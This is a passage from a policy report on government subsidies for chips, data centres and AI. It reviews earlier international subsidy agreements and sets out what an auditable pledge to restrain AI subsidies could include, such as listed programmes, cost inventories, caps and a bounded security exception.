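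The national-security argument is much weaker when states compete with each other for data centres. The United States gets the same computing whether Ohio or Indiana wins. State tax exemptions seem to affect only about a third of construction. If all states dropped them together, some of that third might move abroad, but much of it probably went to one state only because another offered less.

Subsidy contests between allies fall in between. A chip factory in Germany or Japan reduces dependence on Taiwan about as much as one in Arizona, so the allies gain little by outbidding each other. But an ally may keep its supplies at home in an emergency, as Hungary did with fuel in 2026, so each government has some reason to prefer a factory on its own soil.

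The American government sometimes seems willing to risk losing ground to China. In August 2025 the White House agreed to collect 15% of what the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD earned from selling chips in China, according to the American Institute of Physics. Officials can defend the sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. But if they can accept some risk in return for revenue, they could also accept some in return for a joint limit on subsidies.

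### Do chip subsidies harm other countries?

A paper by Thurk and co-authors, finished in February 2026, gives reasons to think that one country's chip subsidy sometimes helps other countries, which complicates the case for a pledge to restrain such subsidies.

Their model covers foundries and the designers that buy from them. It treats each country as having one foundry, whose production cost depends on wages, the quality and type of chip, and the foundry's "experience". In simplified form, ignoring its work on other types of chip, a foundry's experience is:

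Experience = its own past output + 0.14 × the past output of foreign foundries

Each doubling of a foundry's experience lowers its costs by about 22%. A foundry learns an estimated 0.14 times as much from a foreign wafer as from one of its own, but foreign foundries together have often made far more than seven times as many wafers, so it can learn more from their production than from its own.

The researchers estimated this from 17,089 quarterly survey responses, which cover about a fifth of all wafers made for companies without their own factories. When they assumed that foundries learned only from making the same type of chip themselves, the estimated cost reduction was 4.5% per doubling. Allowing learning from a foundry's other chips raised it to 12.4%, and allowing learning across borders raised it to 22.3%.

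The evidence for cross-border learning comes mainly from the prices of latecomers. In one older generation of chips, Taiwan and Japan started with high prices that fell quickly. China entered later at a lower price, which then fell only slowly. The researchers infer that China had already benefited from what the others had learned. They acknowledge that China may instead have subsidised its early production, but reply that other latecomers show the same pattern. That doesn't rule out subsidies, because by their own account every successful follower country used aggressive industrial policy early on. If several governments subsidised each new generation of chips at the start, their prices could follow the same pattern without much learning across borders.

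If the estimate is right and a foreign subsidy leads foreign foundries to make seven million extra wafers, the home foundry gains as much experience as it would from making nearly one million wafers itself. Its costs end up lower than they would have been if it loses fewer orders than that to its subsidised competitors, and higher if it loses more. Either way, companies that buy chips gain from lower prices, and most of them are outside the country that pays the subsidy.

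That makes it hard to call all chip subsidies harmful, but it doesn't show that they are worth the money. Foundries already accept lower profits now to gain experience. The researchers estimate that Taiwanese prices would have been about 9% higher if producers had ignored the future benefit of that experience. A subsidy helps only if it brings a further gain that the company doesn't count, such as a safer supply or what foreign foundries learn from it. The researchers had not yet finished simulating a subsidy race between two countries, so they can't say whether competing subsidies leave the world better off.

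Their data also stop in 2019 and leave out memory chips, which AI systems need in large quantities. Since then, American export controls have restricted what Chinese companies can buy. Thurk and co-authors warn that cross-border learning depends on companies' willingness to share technology. A government that subsidises chips to stay ahead of a rival usually also tries to stop the rival from learning, so the subsidies with the strongest security motive benefit other countries least.

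The model is less useful for comparing how much each government pays. It counts as a subsidy any cost advantage over Taiwan that the researchers can't otherwise explain. That advantage is 6.3% for China, 6.6% for South Korea, 6.8% for Japan and 4.3% for the United States. But cheap electricity or better management would count as a subsidy too. Taiwan also supports its own chipmakers, so an estimate of zero wouldn't mean that a country pays no subsidy.

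In a separate comparison, South Korea's announced spending equals about 5.1% of a year's GDP, against 4.2% for China. Almost all of the Korean total comes from a single $72 billion entry for a programme called the Korean New Deal. If less of that programme went to chips than the researchers assumed, China would move ahead.

Other economic models give mixed support to subsidy races. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026) considers products that become more useful as more people use them. Companies make too few of these products because they don't count the benefit to other users, so a subsidy race between two countries can leave both better off than if neither had intervened. It is uncertain whether chips or AI services have this property.

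*Optimal Trade and Industrial Policies in the Global Economy* (2024) also finds that most large economies gain when each sets the subsidies that suit it best. But when the study drew China's subsidies at random 1,000 times, setting each between a tenth and nearly double its ideal level, China usually gained only a little, and in many cases it lost. Real governments don't know the ideal level, and companies that want more money have reason to exaggerate it.

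Lower chip prices also let companies train and run more AI. People who want AI development to slow down would count that as a harm, and none of these models includes it.

### Did the security label protect programmes?

The best test so far is the change of American administration in January 2025. President Trump had often attacked the CHIPS Act. That June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told senators that the department was renegotiating awards and that the only ones to fail would be "deals that should have never been done in the first place". Axios' *Lutnick confirms CHIPS Act deals are up for renegotiation* (2025) also reports that lawmakers widely saw the programme as key to competing with China. The table, drawn mostly from GAO's audit, shows what happened to the programme's main parts.

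| Support | Size | What happened by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Final factory grants | $30.7 billion for 19 companies | Commerce withdrew none publicly, but changed the terms of many |
| Preliminary factory agreements | 12 companies | At most five received a final award |
| Tax credit for factories | 25% of eligible spending | Congress raised it to 35% |
| National chip research centre | $7.4 billion | Commerce cancelled the award |
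| Institute for simulating chip production | $285 million | Commerce cancelled the award |
| Three research projects on chip packaging | $100 million each | Commerce cancelled one and was not paying the other two |
| The government's own laboratory research | 65 projects | One finished and the others continued |

All of these programmes except the tax credit came from the same defence law, so the security label can't explain why only some survived. A half-built factory had influential defenders in its state, while the cancelled research awards went mostly to young non-profits. Companies with preliminary agreements also planned factories in particular places, but Commerce could abandon those agreements more easily.

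Lutnick (2025) gave a legal reason for cancelling the award to Natcast, the non-profit that ran the research centre. But people who had served on Natcast's board or overseen it told AIP that delays began as soon as the new administration took office, because Commerce's leaders did not approve Natcast's next steps. Those sources had reason to defend their work, though their account suggests that the administration had doubts about Natcast before it announced a legal problem. The institute for simulating chip production had no such legal problem, but Commerce officials told GAO that it did not match the administration's priorities.

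The new administration kept Commerce's $11 billion research fund but chose different recipients. By mid-July 2026, Commerce had used the fund to make three new awards worth $900 million and preliminary awards of about $2 billion for quantum computing. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) describes a similar change across American chip policy, from subsidising foundries to supporting a broad range of AI hardware.

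The new plans were not closely tied to security either. Commerce's new charter for the research centre lists the Defense Department as a member, but officials said in May 2026 that they had not yet contacted it. GAO warns that the delay could prolong American dependence on foreign suppliers, which the programme was supposed to reduce.

Commerce let some companies keep their grants while loosening conditions that benefited the public. Of the 14 companies whose awards it amended, nine received changes to their workforce plans, including the removal of childcare requirements. Commerce also removed profit-sharing clauses from two projects. It gave one company two extra years to finish two factories because the company had added a third that could open sooner. A pledge measured only in dollars would not cover changes like these, even though they make a subsidy more generous.

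In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans announced by its Conservative predecessor, including £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. Labour said the previous government had never set the money aside. Less than a year later, it promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer at the same university. The Conservatives had presented the machine mainly as a tool for research and growth, so this is weak evidence about national-security arguments, but it does show that a government that cancels one computing project may soon want another.

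China can't provide a comparable test because the same party has stayed in power. All three of China's five-year plans for 2011 to 2025 prioritized the chip supply chain.

### Trump's condition on AI limits

President Trump has said how far rivalry with China constrains him, though he was talking about AI rules, not subsidies. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that before meeting President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the month he rejected a slowdown, Trump said he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

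By November Trump was more open to limits. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS, but he did not want regulation to leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He said China had no such restrictions, but since 2023 China has required many public AI services to pass a government security assessment.

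Applied to subsidies, his condition would probably rule out ending chip grants while China kept its own. It need not rule out a joint cut, which would change the two countries' relative positions less. It would also allow states to end data-centre tax breaks that hardly change how much companies build. But nobody can measure in advance how far behind China a particular cut would leave the United States, and the first estimates will come from the companies that receive the money.

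## Have other agreements to limit subsidies held, including those on chips?

The governments that would have to join a pledge to limit AI chip subsidies already meet every year and have discussed each other's chip subsidies for more than a decade. In 2017 they agreed on guidelines for these subsidies, which grew anyway. By mid-2026 the governments had not said whether they would keep sharing information about them. Agreements on other goods have a mixed record. Those that lasted mostly limited something easy to measure, such as the interest rate on a loan, but there are too few to show that this is why they lasted.

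### The chip guidelines

The Governments/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors (GAMS) brings together officials from China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. It grew out of a 1996 deal between Japan and the United States, which followed years of friction over trade. The deal also led to the World Semiconductor Council, in which chip companies from the six economies agree on recommendations to the governments. In *International Cooperation in the Semiconductor Sector*, Wolff (2022) describes drafting the council's charter while working as a lawyer for the American industry. An industry could join only if its government let chips in without tariffs.

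The charter did not mention subsidies, which mattered little to competition between chipmakers in the 1990s. By 2014, subsidies were on the agenda of the Government/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors, whose *Chairman's Summary* (2014) listed "Regional Stimulus" among the topics. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Agreement on Regional Support Guidelines Headlines Meeting of Global Semiconductor Industry, Governments* (2017) reports that the governments endorsed the guidelines in Busan, South Korea, in 2017. By then, subsidies were usually called "regional support".

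Under the guidelines, support for chipmakers should follow WTO rules, be transparent, treat foreign and domestic companies alike and not distort trade or investment. Governments should also avoid subsidies that carry a substantial risk of creating "capacity that is not commercially justified", which goes further than WTO rules. The guidelines cover chip services as well as goods. They also cover shares bought by central or local governments, or by bodies they control, so they apply to both China's chip funds and the American government's stake in Intel.

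The guidelines use firmer wording for lighter duties. Governments "should not" pay harmful subsidies. If another member asks in writing about a programme whose details aren't public, they are "expected" to name the recipients and give the programme's size, duration, loan costs and reasons for any share purchase. Only the duty to consult is worded as "shall". Wolff stresses that the guidelines as a whole are not binding, so a government that ignores them can expect only talks with other members.

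The six governments' shared text on chip subsidies accepts some kinds of support in advance, including basic research, training and research that companies do jointly before they compete on products. It also accepts measures that increase demand for chips without favouring domestic suppliers, with AI as one example. Paying for citizens' AI subscriptions, whichever company they chose, would probably qualify. The text therefore treats deployment subsidies as harmless, or even welcome.

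### How the exchange worked, and why it stalled

The WTO already requires governments to report their subsidies, but many report late, incompletely or not at all. Wolff cites Germany, which reported 11 subsidies for 2006, worth €1.25 billion. A case study found about 180 programmes that Germany should have reported, worth almost €11 billion.

WTO remedies are also slow. Suppose a subsidised Chinese factory wins Brazilian customers from a Korean one. South Korea can tax Chinese chips at its own border, but that doesn't bring back the Brazilian customers, and Brazil has little reason to tax chips it can buy cheaply. South Korea could bring a WTO case, but usually only after the harm is apparent, and by then the Chinese factory is running.

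The GAMS exchange was meant to bring the facts out earlier. At the third workshop on regional support, which Japan hosted in 2018, each region presented and then took questions, according to *2018GAMS千葉会議（第19回）概要*, a summary by JEITA, Japan's electronics industry association. Over two phases, the governments and the industry council reviewed 42 chip programmes. They began a third phase with 12 more in 2023 and discussed those in Berlin in 2024 and Busan in 2025.

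In the World Semiconductor Council's *WSC Joint Statement* (May 2025), the industry announced that it had agreed on two more draft principles, covering grants, loans, loan guarantees and share purchases. It asked the governments to discuss them and to consider whether the regular exchange was worth continuing.

A year later the industry was still waiting for an answer. The World Semiconductor Council (2026) noted in June that the governments had not indicated any plan to hold a workshop on regional support at their October meeting in Sapporo, Japan. The governments had instead scheduled one on chip standards and regulations. The council listed three options: finishing the third phase, starting a fourth, or moving to informal exchanges. Its section on subsidies no longer mentioned the two draft principles.

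The council attributed the difficulty to the governments' "different understanding of the definition and scope" of support, and added that only they could resolve it. Reviewers of the G20 pledge had the same trouble with Saudi Arabia's petrol. The chip guidelines contain a definition based on the WTO's, so a written definition evidently isn't enough if the signatories disagree about which programmes it covers.

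GAMS does not appear to have published any decision from Sapporo about the exchange. The United States may already be looking elsewhere for information. JEITA's *第30回世界半導体会議（WSC）の開催結果について* (2026) reports that in Geneva in June the US delegation described its CHIPS Act support and the use of the OECD's subsidy database. That database can replace much of what the workshops provided, because it relies on company accounts rather than on what governments choose to present. But China and Taiwan are not OECD members, and neither has agreed to accept the database's figures.

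The industry council describes the exchange as a notable success in filling gaps left by the WTO. That is plausible for the sharing of information, but the council helped to design the exchange, and its members have mixed motives. A chipmaker has good reason to want its rivals' subsidies exposed and its own left alone. Executives from TSMC and Samsung, which both receive American factory grants, led two of the six delegations in 2026.

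There is no sign that the guidelines reduced spending. The big American and European chip programmes and China's largest chip fund all came after 2017. Some programmes might have been larger or more discriminatory without the guidelines, but no government has publicly credited the guidelines with a cut.

### The American and European promise on chips

In 2022 the United States and the EU agreed, through their joint Trade and Technology Council, to try to avoid a chip subsidy race. They had more in common than the GAMS members do, because both wanted to depend less on Taiwan and worried about China. That December they agreed to tell each other about their public support for chips, and in 2024 they extended the arrangement for three years.

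The promise set no ceiling on subsidies and did not define a subsidy race. Tréhu (2024), in *Transatlantic Cooperation on Semiconductors*, a paper for an Italian think tank, found that the measures of success were still vague and listed a subsidy race among the remaining risks. Tréhu adds that European governments, whose industry is more exposed to China, resented American restrictions and subsidies that might distort the market.

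Intel's plan for a factory in Magdeburg, Germany, shows how hard it would have been to say that anyone had broken the promise. The German government first offered €6.8 billion towards a €17 billion investment. In 2023 it raised the offer to €9.9 billion, by which time Intel planned to spend about €30 billion. Critics could call this a subsidy race because the subsidy had grown by almost half, but Germany could reply that its share of the cost had fallen from 40% to 33%. Intel abandoned the project in 2025.

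The council appears not to have met since April 2024. Neither side had to withdraw from the promise, because it only required them to share information. Congress broke no written rule between them when it raised the tax credit for chip factories to 35% in 2025.

### Agreements on other goods

The table sets out five other agreements that limit subsidies.

| Agreement | Promise | Who checks | Cost of a breach | What followed |
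|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export credits, 1978 | Lend to foreign buyers on terms no easier than an agreed floor | The other members | Rivals may offer the same terms | Still in use, but China has not joined |
| Aircraft, 1992 | Limit government loans to a third of an aircraft's development cost | The EU and the United States, each watching the other | Consultations | The United States withdrew in 2004 |
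| Farm exports, 1995 and 2015 | Cut export subsidies, then end them | A WTO committee and WTO judges | Retaliatory tariffs | Export subsidies nearly disappeared, other farm support continued |
| Fisheries, 2022 | End subsidies for illegal fishing and for fishing overfished stocks | A WTO committee and WTO judges | Retaliatory tariffs | In force since September 2025 |
| UN biodiversity target, 2022 | Identify harmful subsidies by 2025, then cut them by $500 billion a year by 2030 | Countries' own reports | Nothing | 84% of countries missed the 2025 deadline |

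An export credit is a loan or guarantee that a government gives a foreign customer to help its own companies sell abroad. Suppose, using invented rates, that two governments compete to sell an airline $100 million of aircraft. One offers to lend the money at 2%, when an agreement would have set a minimum of 5%, and the other matches it. Whichever aircraft the airline buys, it pays $3 million less interest in the first year than it would at 5%, and the government that wins the sale bears the cost. Neither exporter gains an advantage, so both treasuries would be better off with the minimum rate.

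The OECD arrangement that sets this interest-rate floor has eleven members, counting the EU as one. The floor moves with the cost of government borrowing, and the arrangement also limits how long buyers may take to repay. Wolff describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement", with no court to enforce it. Members must tell each other about certain offers, and if one breaks the rules, the others may match its terms. Matching can remove the advantage of cheating in a matter of weeks, whereas a WTO case takes years. Members also have a reason to comply because the WTO doesn't treat loans that follow the arrangement's interest-rate rules as banned export subsidies.

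The arrangement has even become stricter in places. In 2021 its members agreed to stop export credits for coal power plants that don't capture their emissions. Members could hold each other to minimum terms, but those terms didn't bind China, which became a very large export lender without joining. Talks that included China began in 2012 and stopped in 2020, and in 2023 the members loosened their own rules to allow longer repayment.

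### Aircraft

The 1992 aircraft agreement came closest to a numerical cap on support for an industry that both sides considered strategic. Airbus relied on loans from European governments to develop new models, and the agreement limited those loans to 33% of the development cost. It also limited indirect support to a percentage of sales. Such support included the benefit that Boeing gained from American military and space research.

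By 2004 Airbus was delivering more aircraft than Boeing, and the United States wanted the loans to stop. It withdrew from the agreement and complained to the WTO, and the EU filed a complaint too. WTO judges found that both sides had paid illegal subsidies. In 2019 they allowed American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, and in 2020 they allowed European tariffs on $4 billion of American goods a year. In 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years.

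Wolff considers 17 years of litigation a poor way to deal with the subsidies. By the time the two sides tired of it, Airbus was already established, and no ruling could undo that. Wolff had urged Boeing to seek a trade case as early as about 1981, so this view partly reflects disappointment. It still applies to chips, because a factory, like an aircraft, lasts for decades after the subsidy that created it.

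### Farm exports and fishing

Limits on farm export subsidies are the clearest success. If a government holds the domestic price of wheat at $200 a tonne while the world price is $150, exporters will sell the surplus abroad only if someone pays them the $50 difference. As with a frozen petrol price, the bill changes with the world price, so a cap on spending alone would allow more subsidised exports when the world price is high and fewer when it is low. The 1995 WTO agreement capped both spending and tonnage, and rich countries had to cut spending by 36% and tonnage by 21% over six years.

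These limits had some effect. In 2005 WTO judges ruled that the EU was exporting more subsidised sugar than it had promised, and the EU overhauled its sugar policy the next year. But a rich country can pay to keep a subsidy for a while. After Brazil won a WTO case against American cotton subsidies, including guarantees for export loans, the United States agreed in 2010 to pay Brazil's cotton industry about $147 million a year. In 2014 it paid another $300 million to end the dispute.

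In 2015, WTO members agreed to abolish farm export subsidies. By then the EU, once the largest user, had stopped paying them. Its spending had fallen from about €10 billion a year in the early 1990s as it replaced high guaranteed prices with direct payments to farmers, which the ban allows. The ban made permanent a change that had mostly happened, and farmers kept receiving the money in another form.

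Fisheries subsidies proved much harder to limit. Wolff notes that governments took nearly 22 years to reach a partial agreement, and that to get there they dropped the rules on subsidies for inputs, including fuel. Governments may still subsidise boats and diesel for a fleet that fishes legally, even if the fleet is larger than fish stocks can support. The agreement has been in force for little more than a year, so its effect on fish stocks or budgets is still unknown.

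It will also lapse in 2029 unless members agree on wider rules or vote to keep it. The deadline can push governments to finish negotiating, but it also lets a few of them end the agreement by refusing to compromise. Something similar happened to a WTO standstill on taxing electronic transmissions, which members had renewed since 1998. They failed to agree on another extension in Cameroon in March 2026, and it expired. The World Semiconductor Council was dismayed, because chipmakers constantly send design data across borders.

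WTO enforcement is weaker than it was when the sugar and cotton cases ended. Its appeals body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave it unresolved. In January 2020 the United States, Japan and the EU proposed tougher subsidy rules, under which a government would have to prove that certain very large subsidies did no serious harm. They had not finalised the proposal when Wolff described it in 2022.

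### The biodiversity target

Almost every country accepted the biodiversity target, though the United States is not a party to the convention behind it. The first step was only to identify subsidies that harm nature, such as payments for clearing forest, and most countries failed to do it on time. Countries had also missed an earlier target to end or reform these subsidies by 2020.

A government that hasn't produced a list may still be willing to cut subsidies. Some poor countries lack the staff to compile one, and the harm is harder to define than a gap between two petrol prices, since the same payment to a farmer may protect one field and ruin another. But half of COFFIS's founders were also late, though they had only fossil fuel subsidies to list, and there was no penalty for missing either deadline.

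### Why some limits lasted

The GAMS governments opened their chip markets and in 2006 agreed to abolish tariffs on packages containing several chips, but they could not agree on what counts as a subsidy. Tariff rates are published, so any importer can check whether a tariff is zero. Support for a chip factory takes many forms, and only some of it is public.

A measurable limit is only part of the explanation, because tariffs and subsidies also differ in other ways. The economist Chad Bown and the lawyer Jennifer Hillman, whom Wolff quotes, point out that some subsidies do good, for example by paying for research that private companies would neglect. They add that the best targets for support change with technology, so a rigid cap would be inefficient. A government can therefore have respectable reasons for refusing to limit chip subsidies that it wouldn't have for keeping a tariff.

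Transparency alone has a poor record. In 1979 the OECD set up a steel committee so that governments could see each other's investment plans before they paid for new mills. The G20 called for another steel forum in 2016, but China, the largest steelmaker, is not in it. Excess capacity moved between countries but persisted.

Penalties don't fully explain which agreements held. The export-credit arrangement has lasted for almost half a century without a court, while the aircraft dispute took 17 years to settle despite the threat of billions of dollars in tariffs. The export-credit members could respond quickly to one another and shared an interest in spending less. A government loses nothing by giving up an export subsidy that its rivals would have matched, as long as they give it up too. This is less true of chip subsidies, because governments also want the factories for security reasons.

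There are too few cases to separate these explanations. Five yes-or-no features (a numerical limit, outside checks, a penalty, the main rivals as members, and a shared saving) can combine in 32 ways, and there are fewer than ten agreements to compare. The features also tend to occur together. Governments write precise rules with real penalties for subsidies they are ready to give up, as the EU was with farm export subsidies by 2015, so that readiness may explain both the strict rules and the good results.

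The aircraft agreement is a useful exception to that pattern. Governments on both sides still wanted to support their manufacturers, yet they accepted a numerical limit on that support, and the agreement lasted 12 years. It ended after one side's company overtook the other's. A limit on chip subsidies would also come under the most strain when one side's company overtook the other's.

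## What would a checkable commitment to restrain AI subsidies contain?

A checkable commitment would name the support it covers, start from published costs and cap them. It would also let outsiders inspect the records soon enough for the other signatories to respond. No group of governments has written such a commitment, so its likely weak points have to be inferred from the fuel pledge and from how governments already support AI. The hardest one to fix is that much AI support never appears in a budget.

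### Naming the support

The G20 pledged to phase out "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies, which left each government to decide what it had promised. An AI pledge could instead include an annex naming the programmes it covers, such as the American tax credit for chip factories, China's chip funds and Ohio's data-centre exemption. Naming programmes would also avoid the dispute that stalled the chip governments' exchange of information, whose members had a written definition of support but disagreed about which programmes it covered. Officials could check whether Ohio's exemption was on the list without first agreeing that it was a subsidy.

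A government could avoid the list by replacing a listed programme with a new one, so the annex also needs a general rule. The pledge might cover any measure that gives AI developers, data centres and chipmakers more than half of its benefit. Federal bonus depreciation, which most American businesses can claim, would probably fall outside that rule. But the rule would apply if a state extended its data-centre exemption to all business equipment and data centres still claimed 60% of the value. It would miss a measure that kept their share at 45%.

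The list must also reach state and provincial governments. They grant many of the tax breaks, and they signed none of the fuel pledges.

### A starting inventory

Governments can't promise to hold a subsidy steady if they don't know what it costs. Good Jobs First, an American watchdog that campaigns against corporate subsidies, reported in April 2026 that at least 14 states do not disclose how much revenue they lose to data-centre tax breaks. States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026) lists them as Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, Missouri, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Utah. It also reports that 38 states offer such incentives, so more than a third of those states do not disclose the cost.

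*Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska 2025), an earlier Good Jobs First report, found that some agencies lack cost data, some have no duty to publish it and some cannot because of tax privacy laws. Indiana had approved seven companies for its exemption, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but its analysts said they could not give the cost because too few had claimed the exemption so far. Privacy rules are therefore most likely to keep a subsidy's cost secret when only a few companies receive it, and signatories would have to waive those rules for covered programmes.

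Even states that publish a total may not disclose which companies benefit. Only 11 of the 36 states with data-centre subsidies name them, according to Governing, an American magazine. Forward Kentucky's *Most states don't disclose which companies get data center incentives, report finds* reports that developers often use nondisclosure agreements, project code names and subsidiaries to stay anonymous.

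Good Jobs First believes that most of the 14 states are violating Statement 77, an accounting standard that requires governments to disclose the revenue they lose to tax abatements. The group wants the exemptions abolished, and its reading of the standard is disputable, but anyone can check whether a state publishes a figure. *South Carolina Fails To Disclose Data Center Tax Breaks* (Tega Cay Sun, 2026) reports that the group recommends disclosure back to fiscal year 2017, with Nevada as a model. Nevada's controller publishes the share of revenue that each local government loses.

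A standstill on AI subsidies would give governments reason to exaggerate their starting figure, because a higher one would leave more room to spend. By contrast, governments gave the G20 low figures for their fuel subsidies. Reporting ten years of figures would make a sudden jump in the starting year look suspicious.

Figures reported in good faith can also be badly wrong. Virginia first estimated that its exemption cost $81 million in fiscal 2022. The next year's evaluation used a new method and estimated $411 million for the same year. If Virginia had signed a standstill based on the first figure, its subsidy would have seemed to grow fivefold even if it had granted no new exemptions. The signatories would need a rule for restating the starting figure whenever a method changes.

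An inventory still misses support whose value nobody has estimated. Data-centre operators negotiate discounts with electricity utilities. The value of these discounts is often undisclosed, and LeRoy and Tarczynska left them out of their totals.

### Standstill, caps and end dates

The G20 pledge did not forbid new subsidies, and governments introduced many in 2022. A standstill would forbid them if it froze each subsidy's conditions as well as its rate. Congress would have broken that commitment when it raised the chip tax credit in 2025. The Commerce Department would have broken it when it dropped Intel's milestones, even though Intel's award didn't increase.

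Freezing the terms of Ohio's exemption would not have contained its cost, which reached nearly $1.6 billion without a change in the law. Containing the cost requires a dollar cap. In 2025, LeRoy and Tarczynska found that none of the state exemptions limited what one company could save or what the whole programme could cost in a year, and they recommended both limits. A state could apply a cap by collecting the tax and refunding part of it. If companies claimed $1.6 billion under a $400 million cap, each would get back 25 cents of every dollar claimed. The state would know its largest possible bill in advance, though companies would dislike the uncertainty about their refunds.

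An end date fixes the vagueness of "medium term" only if it applies to the last payment. The federal credit for chip factories closes to projects that start after this month, but the treasury will keep paying for years. In 2025, six states had data-centre exemptions with no end date. A government can also extend a deadline just before it arrives, so the pledge should treat every extension as a new subsidy, which the standstill forbids.

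These rules would be hard to apply to deals that governments have already signed. Amazon's agreement with Ohio can run until 2055, and ending it early could lead to a lawsuit. Governments might also hurry to sign contracts while they were still negotiating the pledge. Setting the pledge's starting date a year before its signing would remove most of the reward for rushing.

### A bounded security exception

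Few governments would sign a pledge that stopped them from securing chips for their armed forces. But a security exception without limits could cover most chip subsidies, as well as subsidies for the mines that supply the industry.

A narrower exception would cover only chips and computing that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use themselves. It would have a maximum cost and an expiry date, and each government would publish the yearly total even if it kept the contracts secret. Congress reserved 9% of its factory funding for the military programme Secure Enclave, so a ceiling of 10% of a country's starting total would have left room for it. To spend more than that on military supply, a government would have to cut a civilian subsidy.

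The exception could not separate military from civilian benefits inside one factory, because money for a secure production line also helps pay for the building, engineers and power supply that the company uses for its commercial chips.

### Where support could move

Suppose a government has reached its cap and wants to give an AI company another $300 million a year (these figures are invented). It could buy $3 billion of the company's shares and accept a 2% return when private investors would want 12%, and its accounts would show an investment. Its defence ministry could pay $1.3 billion a year for computing worth $1 billion, which would look like ordinary procurement. Or a state-owned utility could sell the company's data centres a steady gigawatt of electricity at 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour below cost. The utility's other customers might bear that cost, and the subsidy would not appear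 in the budget.

Governments have changed the form of their support before. The EU replaced much of its farm export subsidy with direct payments to farmers. The American government took shares in Intel in exchange for the company's grants, although on terms that removed most of the subsidy.

Auditors can compare each of these transactions with an ordinary commercial one. According to the World Semiconductor Council, the 2017 chip guidelines call for governments to act on market-based expectations of long-term returns and risk. For share purchases, the test is whether a private investor would have bought on the same terms. This is easy to judge for a listed company such as Intel and much harder for a start-up whose shares have no market price. Defence contracts are harder still, because the ministry may be a product's only buyer. For electricity, auditors can compare the price a data centre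 pays with the cost of supplying it, including the cost of any new power station it made necessary.

### Auditing the money

In the G20's reviews, each country largely decided what its reviewers could examine. Outside auditors of an AI pledge would need tax records, loan agreements, power contracts and the terms of share purchases. They could publish the totals without revealing company secrets.

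LeRoy and Tarczynska recommend requiring companies to report their savings to a state agency and penalizing those that don't. The companies' figures would be a useful check on the state's because companies and the state have different reasons to misreport. If a state records $400 million in exemptions and the companies report $700 million, auditors know that roughly $300 million is missing from the state's records.

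The table shows what auditors could learn from each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Grants, share purchases and total defence spending | Tax relief, cheap land and cheap power |
| Tax accounts | Revenue given up, if an agency calculates it | Costs that states don't calculate or can't publish |
| Company filings | Grants, tax credits and some loans | Recipients hidden behind subsidiaries, and details that companies combine into one total |
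| Chip shipments | How many chips a buyer received | Who paid for them |
| Power use | Roughly how large a data centre is | The price it pays for electricity |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Tax, loan and land terms |

Company filings may become less useful in the United States. In August 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission said that a large group of data-centre securitisations did not need the disclosures required for similar deals, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026). A securitisation sells investors a claim on future income, such as a data centre's rent, and the disclosures could have helped auditors see how a project was financed.

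### Checking compute is a different job

Recent research on verifying AI agreements is mostly about computing hardware. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations science brief, explains that compute is one of the most promising things to check because researchers cannot yet read the inner workings of an AI model well enough to prove its properties to another party.

The proposals rely heavily on physical signs. Of the eight that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, six would use satellites to look for hidden computing capacity, five would monitor power consumption and five would protect whistleblowers. None of the detection measures it lists involves a budget or a tax account. The paper also considers whether such measures would still work if the limit on computing were lowered and more actors could break it.

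*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A site with 100,000 of them needs as much power as a small city, and its transmission lines can be visible in public satellite images. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses less confidence that inspectors would find a secret data centre and recommends tracking the chips themselves. Both can be right, because someone hiding chips could spread them over many small buildings, which would be harder to spot than one large site.

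Subsidies pose almost the opposite problem. Governments rarely hide a factory or data centre they have helped pay for, and ministers often attend the opening, but the terms of the support stay hidden. For example, a satellite image of a new data centre in Utah would not show that the state chose not to collect sales tax on its servers.

Auditors can still use physical evidence to spot an implausible subsidy report. Suppose a new site has a 100-megawatt connection and half of that power reaches AI chips that draw 700 watts each, which is enough for about 71,000 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost $2.1 billion, and a 6% sales tax exemption would be worth nearly $130 million. If the state reported that the exemption cost $10 million, auditors would have good reason to ask for the invoices.

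*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to oversee the use of thousands of advanced chips, based on security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. It finds that the technology needs significant further research before states could rely on it. Auditing subsidies needs no new hardware, but governments would have to open confidential records. Whistleblowers would help with both kinds of check if the pledge protected officials who had signed nondisclosure agreements with developers.

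*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn broad aims into concrete claims that somebody can check. "We will restrain AI subsidies" is too vague to check, but an auditor with the tax records could confirm or refute a claim such as "No company received more than $50 million in data-centre tax relief in fiscal 2027."

A limit on computing could require a subsidy. The draft treaty suggests subsidised electricity as one way to get chip owners to cooperate when governments gather AI chips into monitored sites. A country that signed both the treaty and a commitment to restrain AI subsidies would need the commitment to exempt that electricity.

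### How quickly must someone notice a breach?

A simple model shows why speed matters. Suppose two countries have promised to restrain their AI subsidies, and each year we compare how each country does with how it would have done if both had kept the promise. If both restrain, each gets 0. If only one subsidises, it gains 3 and the other loses 4. If both subsidise, each loses 1. In any single year, each country does better by subsidising, whatever the other does, but when both subsidise, both end up worse off than if they had restrained.

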